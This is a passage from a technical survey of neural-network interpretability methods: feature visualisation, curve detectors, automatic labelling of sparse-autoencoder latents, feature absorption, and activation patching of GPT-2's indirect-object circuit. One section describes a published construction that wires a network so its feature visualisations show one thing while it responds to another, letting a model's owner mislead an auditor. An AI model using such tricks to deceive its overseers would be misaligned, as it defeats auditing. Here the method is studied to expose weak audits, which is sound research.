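The hidden-patch results are more damaging, because identifying causes was supposed to be the strength of computed images. The computed images helped people a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, without using any reference images, was correct 63% of the time. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but were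 barely above chance on many others. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a square patch of fixed size may not precisely cover the relevant part of an image, which limits how well anyone could do.

Both studies used InceptionV1. A follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), reported that larger, more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret.

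### Feathers, doughnuts and cats

People might do badly because they misread good images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a problem in the images themselves. They began by building a network whose visualisations were wrong on purpose. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. They then wired these into a new unit, A, roughly as follows, with k a very large number:

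B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, the feather unit. While a program is computing a visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although in photographs A responds to feathers and does not respond to doughnuts. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, because a visualisation looks unlike a photograph at every stage from noise to finished image. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A model's owner could therefore choose which visualisations an auditor who did not train the model would see.

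Olah and colleagues argue that a visualisation establishes a causal link because everything in it was added to make the unit fire more. Each part of A's doughnut does raise A's activation in the computed image, but doughnuts in photographs don't. So a causal link found in a computed image may not hold in photographs.

Ordinary networks contain no such trick, but they might still process the two kinds of image differently. To check, Geirhos and colleagues used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. They fed the visualisation of a class, such as "cat", back through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for cat photographs. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class would typically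 score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. For example, if two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.5, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph had 0.3, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.4 to the cat photographs would score 0.5.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the cat visualisation activated those layers no more like a cat photograph than a picture of a pizza would. The score rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end is unsurprising, since the program had adjusted the image to excite a unit there.

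Geirhos and colleagues accept that a low score in the earliest layers might be harmless, because a drawing of a cat also has different edges and colours from a photograph of one. But they point out that the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. If the network recognises cats in photographs by their paws and ears, a good visualisation should activate the paw and ear units too. The test covers one visualisation method and the last layer of one network, so it doesn't show that the pictures of earlier units are equally misleading. A high score also wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right.

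### What the highest point leaves open

A better program might find more natural images, but there is a limit to what any maximum can reveal. Consider two units that each take a single input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = max(0, 100x − 99)

The first unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The second's stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises sharply to 1. Both peak at x = 1, and a program looking for the lowest activation could return x = 0 for both. (The second unit is also 0 at many other points, but a barely noticeable upward slope would make x = 0 its only minimum.) Someone who sees only these extremes can't tell the units apart. At x = 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0, so any single prediction for that point must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. The viewer also can't tell whether the activation there is nearer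 the top or the bottom of the range.

Unit g is an ordinary ReLU with a weight of 100 and an offset of −99. With images, f would respond to anything somewhat like a dog and g only to an almost perfect match, but both would have the same visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general limit on predicting a function from its extremes. They assumed that the viewer knows exactly where the function is highest and lowest and its values there, which is more than real visualisations provide. A viewer who ignores where these points are and always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. No method of predicting from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any function and any method, there is another function with the same extremes on which the method is wrong by at least half the range somewhere. This remains true if the viewer knows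 that the function is a neural network, never decreases, or consists of straight pieces.

If the viewer knows that the function is a single straight line, they can rule out g and predict every other point exactly. A line has the form ax + b, so a value of 0 at x = 0 gives b = 0, and a value of 1 at x = 1 then gives a = 1.

Even this works only for one input. With two inputs, the corresponding function is ax + cy + b. If its lowest value is 0 at (0, 0) and its highest is 1 at (1, 1), then b = 0 and a + c = 1, but many pairs of weights fit. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the value at (1, 0) is 0.9, and with the weights swapped it is 0.1. An image has many thousands of inputs. A known limit on how quickly the function can change also helps, but only if the limit is strict.

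The theorem implies that a visualisation alone, however good, cannot justify a claim about the rest of the unit's behaviour. It doesn't show that trained networks are usually as awkward as g, and a person who also looks at photographs that moderately excite the unit will quickly tell f from g.

### Newer methods

Much recent work has tried to get readable images from newer networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier methods worked poorly on networks more modern than VGG, a 2014 design. It presents MACO, a method that works on larger networks while assuming as little as possible about what an image should look like. MACO can also mark where in an image the pattern that excites the unit appears.

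*VITAL* (2025) reports that MACO's images still tend to repeat the same pattern, and that its own method gives cleaner pictures in which the class is usually recognisable. In the paper's test, a classifier that had not been trained specifically on these classes named the right class for about 13% of MACO's images for the network ResNet-50, compared with 69% of real photographs. All the methods, including VITAL, had difficulty with complicated arrangements of objects.

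Recognisable images look more plausible, but they may not reflect the network's processing more accurately. A method could produce a recognisable image of a cat that activates the middle layers quite differently from a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method test it with their layer-by-layer comparison.

### The curve detectors

Defenders of feature visualisation do not rely on the images alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that the technique would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using it for exploration, in combination with other methods. On this view, a visualisation suggests a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for it has to come from other methods.

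The best-supported example is a family of ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, whose visualisations show curves, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of them, 3b:379, in particular detail. Its visualisations remained curves even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images, so the unit probably doesn't respond equally strongly to something unrelated.

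Cammarata then sorted more than 800 patches of photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches without a curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But the unit fires weakly far more often than strongly, and many of the patches that excited it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs and calculated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation.

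Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they visualised which lower units had caused the unit to fire on such patches, they often found faint curves that the labeller had missed. This explanation is reasonable, but the check itself relies on feature visualisation, and a second person's labels would have been more convincing.

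Artificial drawings gave cleaner evidence, because the researchers could control exactly what was in them. Curves at the right angle raised the activation by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them off. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but some barely visible changes in angle or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. Such abrupt changes make it hard to predict the unit's behaviour from its highest activation.

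The researchers also rotated photographs that excited one of the units. As its activation faded, the next unit in the family began to fire, as expected if the units detect the same shape at different angles. The ten units did not cover every angle, but other units that respond to two angles partly filled the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors, not apparent from single units, for angles in the gaps.

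The weights provide further evidence. A curve detector in 3b receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of curves facing the opposite way. Olah and colleagues could read a method for detecting curves from this arrangement, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as one would expect.

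Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, building lines from edges and curves from lines, without copying the trained weights. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the original units do, across a range of sizes and angles. Labelling a picture "curve" would not have been enough to build them. However, the comparison used drawings, and the handmade units work less well than the originals with varied colours and textures, so they reproduce the main method but not everything the network learned.

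Cammarata and colleagues spent months on these ten units, although they had expected to spend a week. Curves are also a relatively easy case, since a computer can draw them and the units lie only a few layers from the pixels. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a dog-head detector with heads rendered from a three-dimensional model, but they concede that such tests take much more effort for complex features.

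## Labels attached to units and features

An SAE has too many latents for anyone to study each one as closely as Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve detectors, so most get only a quick label. A program ranks a large collection of texts or pictures by how strongly each one activates the unit or latent, and a person or language model names what the top ten or twenty have in common, such as "dogs".

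Language models now write most of these labels because it is cheap. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Precision and recall

The label "dogs" can be wrong because the latent fires on things other than dogs or because it stays silent on some dogs. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases fitting the label in which the latent fires.

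Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times in a collection of texts, and its 20 strongest firings are all on mentions of dogs. A researcher labels it "dogs". In fact only 300 of the 1,000 firings are on dogs, and the texts mention dogs 600 times. Then

precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

recall = 300 / 600 = 50%

So the label is wrong for most firings, and the latent misses half the dogs. The top 20 didn't reveal the low precision because they are only 2% of the firings and the researcher chose them for their unusual strength. Of the other 980 firings, 280 (29%) are on dogs. A random sample of 20 firings would have included about six dogs, and the researcher would probably have noticed the problem.

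The researcher could not have discovered the low recall by sampling firings, because the latent did not fire on the 300 dogs it missed. To find them, the researcher has to search the texts for dogs without using the latent.

Researchers often combine the two figures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.375. These measures count a faint firing as much as a strong one, so they can understate how well a label fits. If the firings on dogs had an average strength of 7 and the others an average of 1, dogs would account for 2,100 of the latent's total activation of 2,800, or 75%. Cammarata and colleagues weighted the curve detector's firings in this way. Which measure is fairer depends on whether the rest of the network responds to weak firings.

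Some researchers now sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the language model that writes the label up to ten of the latent's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its firings when ranked by strength. Another model then uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on excerpts from different articles. Half of these are random excerpts on which the latent does not fire. A harder version of the test replaces that half with excerpts on which the latent does not fire but another with a similar direction does.

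### One unit on four collections of text

Precision and recall also depend on which texts the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, give the example of unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing label.

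The researchers then tested how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a unit's top sentences or a random selection. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences and 14% of the random sets. However, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in BERT's activations, so a clear pattern does not show that a unit is special.

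Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close together and alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ in subject between collections. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, one of whom found almost three times as many per direction as another.

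For about 1.6% of pairings of a unit with a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. That is far more than chance would produce, but the figure in any single collection was 23% to 30%, so most trends a researcher would find in one collection did not hold in all four.

BERT is an old model, and the study used only its summary of each sentence, but later researchers have found the same problem with SAEs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a 2024 case in which a feature for refusing requests, identified in chat data, failed to carry over to web text. They also imagine testing a translation system on sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. For any unit, the labels "doctor" and "man" would then have the same precision and recall,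 but only one of them would suggest that the system infers a person's gender from their profession. The researcher would need different sentences to tell which label is right.

### Scoring labels by simulation

With hundreds of thousands of labels, researchers also need an automatic way to check them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a label for each unit in GPT-2 XL. A language model then read the label and some excerpts, and guessed the unit's activation on every word. The label's score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the guesses, g:

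r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²]

where ā and ḡ are the averages over all the words. Take the words "the old dog slept", with real activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0. If the model guesses 0, 0, 5 and 0, the score is 1, since only the pattern matters and not the scale. If it guesses 0, 5, 5 and 0, because the label wrongly mentions age as well as dogs, the score falls to 0.58.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 units. Only about 1,700 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's post on the work, GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, but they improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each label based on how the unit responded to them.

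*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to SAEs. Latents appear easier to label than units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, labels predicted the activations of randomly chosen latents significantly better than those of randomly chosen units. For 82% of the latents, no unit in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE had not just copied single units. These results are evidence in favour of SAEs, but the comparison with units still scores labels by how well they predict activations.

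Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested what a high score is worth. They took 300 of the labels from Bills and colleagues that had scored at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list about 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the unit fired. To measure precision, they collected words on which the unit did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Average recall was 0.64 and average precision 0.50. (Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.) Some of the errors were strange:

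| Label | Fires, as the label predicts | Silent, though the label applies | Fires, though the label does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | In a sentence about improving a website |
| Words for colours | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | In a sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | In a sentence about turning a doorknob |

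The labels had an average F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random units. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so a measure weighted by activation strength might have given higher scores. But weighting would not remove the error on "Thursday", where the unit should have fired according to its label and did not.

Labels with such errors could score above 0.8 because the scoring used only ten excerpts, five with the unit's strongest firings and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.05% with five random excerpts and 0.5% with 50. Tests of recall therefore need examples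 chosen to fit the label.

Labels can also be too vague to test. Over 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether pasta or flour counts. Similarly, if a unit labelled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" fires on a question mark, we can't tell whether the label was right.

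Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify units that the network uses. They chose tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is" and copied in units' activations from a run with a different country. If the units carry the location, the answer should change to the other country's capital. Units chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as units chosen at random, except for units labelled as responding to numbers. Choosing units whose activations closely followed the relevant words worked much better. This is a serious problem for using the labels to decide which parts of a model to edit. It counts less against the labels as descriptions of when a unit fires.

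### Scores that ignore the label

Many researchers now use a simpler score, in which a language model judges whether marked words in an excerpt fit the label. In some excerpts the latent fired on the marked words, and in others it did not fire and a program marked words at random.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way the program built these excerpts revealed the answer. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, excerpts with real firings had 1.9 marked words on average, while silent excerpts had 3.6. A rule that counted the marks without using the label was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 83.8% for the language models. This rule required knowing how many marks the silent excerpts contained. A version that estimated this from the marks themselves was still more accurate than the language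 models on 500 new latents, at 90.2% against 84.4%.

The judges do not seem to have used the trick, since removing it left one judge's scores about the same. Chen does not claim that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But when a rule that ignores the label can get 97%, a score of 84% is weak evidence that the label is good. Chen suggests reporting the best such rule's score beside every score and repeating the test with shuffled labels. On 49 latents, with excerpts that did not give away the answer, a different scorer's guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it was given the right labels and at 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones. The labels therefore contained information, but they left most of the latents' behaviour unexplained.

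Heap and colleagues found that random networks can also earn high label scores. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that two other common measures of SAE quality are too unreliable to use.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even a careful labeller can produce a poor label if the SAE has divided a concept in a way that no short phrase describes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which anyone can check. They asked language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, for the first letter of a word and looked for latents that tracked it.

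Chanin and colleagues sometimes found two latents where they might have expected one. In one dictionary, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it tends to increase with the size of the dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of San Francisco, which had one latent in a dictionary of one million latents, two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a serious problem, because a narrower label such as "starts with a lowercase l" can still be accurate.

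The researchers were more worried by latent 6510 in layer 3, which seemed to detect words starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fired instead. Its direction was only slightly similar to the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as similar as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. When they ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect nearly vanished.

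Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed part of the more general feature. The SAE's training objective rewards it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, and that the activations for "short" are

x = s + w

For "short", an SAE with separate latents for s and w copies x perfectly by giving each a strength of 1. Its penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, is 2λ. An SAE that replaces w with the combined direction (s + w)/√2 copies x equally well using only that latent, at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. For "snake" or "silver", both SAEs use the latent for s and have a penalty of λ. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty, with an equally good copy, if its "starts with S" latent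 does not activate on "short".

The same thing happened in a small experiment with four planted features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. Its precision stayed perfect, but its recall fell to 20/25, or 80%, and a list of its strongest firings would not show the cases it missed.

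To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter a linear probe could identify even though all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They think the true rate is higher than they measured because their rule ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The method does not work in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter elsewhere.

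Changing how many latents are active does not solve the problem. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many. No SAE matched the linear probe. First letters are an unusually tidy case, but many concepts contain more specific ones, as mathematics contains algebra. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a design for such hierarchies, still uses the first-letter test to measure both splitting and absorption.

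Splitting also makes it harder to label latents distinctly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compares five latents with different coffee-related labels. The researchers chose a group of words to fit each label and expected each latent to respond most to its own group, but they could not tell the five apart this way. A label such as "coffee" might predict when each latent fires without showing how it differs from the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing whether a label separates a latent from its neighbours.

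### Latents that miss matching texts

First letters are easy to check because a computer can list every word that starts with S, but most labels have no such list. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall without using labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the latent fire. They left out the label because labels were often too general, and including one made the new texts less likely to make the latent fire.

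Most latents with high-scoring labels fired on more than half of the new texts they should have fired on. But of 1,347 latents with labels scoring at least 0.9 in a large dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of those texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. People rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so poor imitations explain few of the failures.

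The problem grew with dictionary size, as it did for absorption. On average, 92% to 94% of new texts made a latent fire in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, compared with 85% to 87% in dictionaries of about a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million words or parts of words and still fired on shortened excerpts. This filter excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries, and the researchers acknowledge that it favours common and simple ones.

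### Searching for counterexamples

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to prove labels wrong. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, they report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences similar to the ones that activate a latent expose this better than unrelated sentences do. For example, if a latent labelled "dogs" fires only on guide dogs, a sentence about a sheepdog will show that the label is too broad, while a sentence about the weather will not.

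Several newer systems build such tests into the labelling. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe SAGE, an AI agent that proposes several explanations for each latent and designs tests to choose between them. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads the label and writes some texts that should activate the latent and some that should not, and the label's score is the difference in activation between the two sets. Almost any label will score well if the second set is about something completely different. *DECODE* (2026) has people check whether a label fits all of a latent's activating examples and none of the others, and marks the label for revision if it fails either test.

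The most thorough search concerns latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these by comparing texts in which a model works through a problem with texts that contain no reasoning, and picking the latents whose activations differ most. But the reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picked 100 latents this way for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent into texts without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

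For the remaining latents, a language model proposed explanations and wrote texts to test them. It produced texts without reasoning that activated the latents, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the latents met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature, which was that it should activate on reasoning, not on the typical vocabulary of reasoning alone, and should still activate when the reasoning is paraphrased.

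That standard is strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who searches hard enough will find exceptions to almost any label. Even the curve detectors sometimes fire on patches without a curve. A counterexample disproves the claim that a latent fires only on reasoning, but it doesn't establish the latent's precision, which depends on how often such texts occur. The evidence from the inserted words is harder to dismiss, because "wait" and "therefore" are common in ordinary writing.

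The results also do not rule out an internal representation of reasoning in language models. Ma and colleagues argue mathematically that an SAE might miss it because reasoning takes a different form in every text. The SAE would have to describe it with many small strengths, and the penalty would push most of them to zero. A word like "wait" is the same each time, so a single latent can represent it with little penalty. If this argument is right, a latent labelled "reasoning" may reliably detect the word "wait" instead.

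## Changing the network to test a causal claim

Even an accurate label describes only when a unit or latent fires. To test whether the network uses that unit or latent, researchers change its activation while the network runs and measure the effect on the output.

Researchers ablate a part of a network by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The simplest choice is zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of other inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on one other input.

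Activation patching is the same operation as resample ablation, but researchers usually choose the other input so that they can predict the result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and pastes in the stored activations. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

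To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of some direction to its activations:

x ← x + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets how hard they push. Adding a "dog" direction might make a language model write about dogs.

Researchers test whether a unit fires on dogs, and whether an observer can tell from it if a dog is present, without changing the network. Ablation, patching and steering can't establish either claim. An ablation can support the claim that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs, but it doesn't reveal what the unit contributes. Patching can also support a claim about which algorithm the network uses, if the hypothesis predicts a specific output, as in Geiger and colleagues' test of a network that adds three numbers. Steering gives the weakest evidence. It shows that the output changes when a researcher adds a direction to the network's activations, but the network may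 never produce the resulting activations itself.

Researchers often report how much of a behaviour a patch restores. Suppose the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". (A logit is the number a language model computes for each possible next word before it converts these numbers to probabilities.) The score is 3.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, called the clean run, and −1.0 on the Colosseum prompt, called the corrupted run. After the researcher patches one component from the clean run into the corrupted run, the score is 2.0. Then

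share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

A patch with no effect would give 0, and one that fully restored the clean score would give 1. The shares for different components need not add up to 1, since two components may each restore most of the behaviour alone. Some researchers leave out the corrupted score and divide the patched score by the clean one, which here would give 0.67.

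### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

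A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out most of this algorithm. An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones, weighting each earlier word by a number called its attention. The 26 heads fall into seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
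|---|---|
| Previous token | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and records its position |
| Induction | Finds the first "John" by way of the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | Passes this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
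| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The team found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced what a single head sends directly to the output with what it would have sent in a matching sentence with three unrelated names. For three heads, this sharply reduced the preference for "Mary", and the team called these the name movers. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' attention, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued towards the input.

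They also tested what the heads do. When they applied a name mover's weights to a name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they tested whether the heads pass on the repeated name or its position. Patching in activations with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position, which an ablation could not have revealed.

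Wang and colleagues set three tests for the finished circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To measure F(C), they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average activation on sentences that had the same template but three different names. This replacement keeps information about grammar and removes information about which name is right.

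Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.

The completeness test is harder to pass. Suppose a network has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either would be perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that included only one would miss half the mechanism. The team therefore required

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

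to be small for every set of heads K within the circuit. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage to both. There are too many sets to try them all. The differences were small for random sets and for whole types of heads, but when the team searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The circuit clearly leaves out something important, and since the worst sets mixed heads of several types, the team couldn't say what.

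Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v and K together gives a different score from removing K alone. Every head passed, but the smallest changes were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a difference of only 0.1 on the faithfulness test, which was better than the circuit that included them. But tests with random sets of heads were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the less complete one.

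The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team added a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The circuit also explains only part of the computation. They studied only attention heads and left the MLPs, the layers that process each word position separately, intact, but the model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer.

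### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with other reasonable procedures.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, the scores were much higher. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every word position instead of only where the circuit did not specify a head. Scores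 also fell when they replaced activations with ones from single sentences instead of averages, although this difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.

The score also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a more serious criticism than the choice of average, because an explanation of how the model handles a sentence should hold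 for most sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those parts. They showed this dependence with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. Both results are correct, so whether the connection counts as essential depends on the ablation used.

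Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this program. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to ablate connections, and compared the results of all three with the correct circuit for the ablation the methods used. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score is still informative, but only when it is reported with the ablation used and the task that ablation implies.

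### Selective units that turn out not to matter

It is tempting to assume that a unit that fires almost exclusively on dogs is important for recognising them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They defined

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

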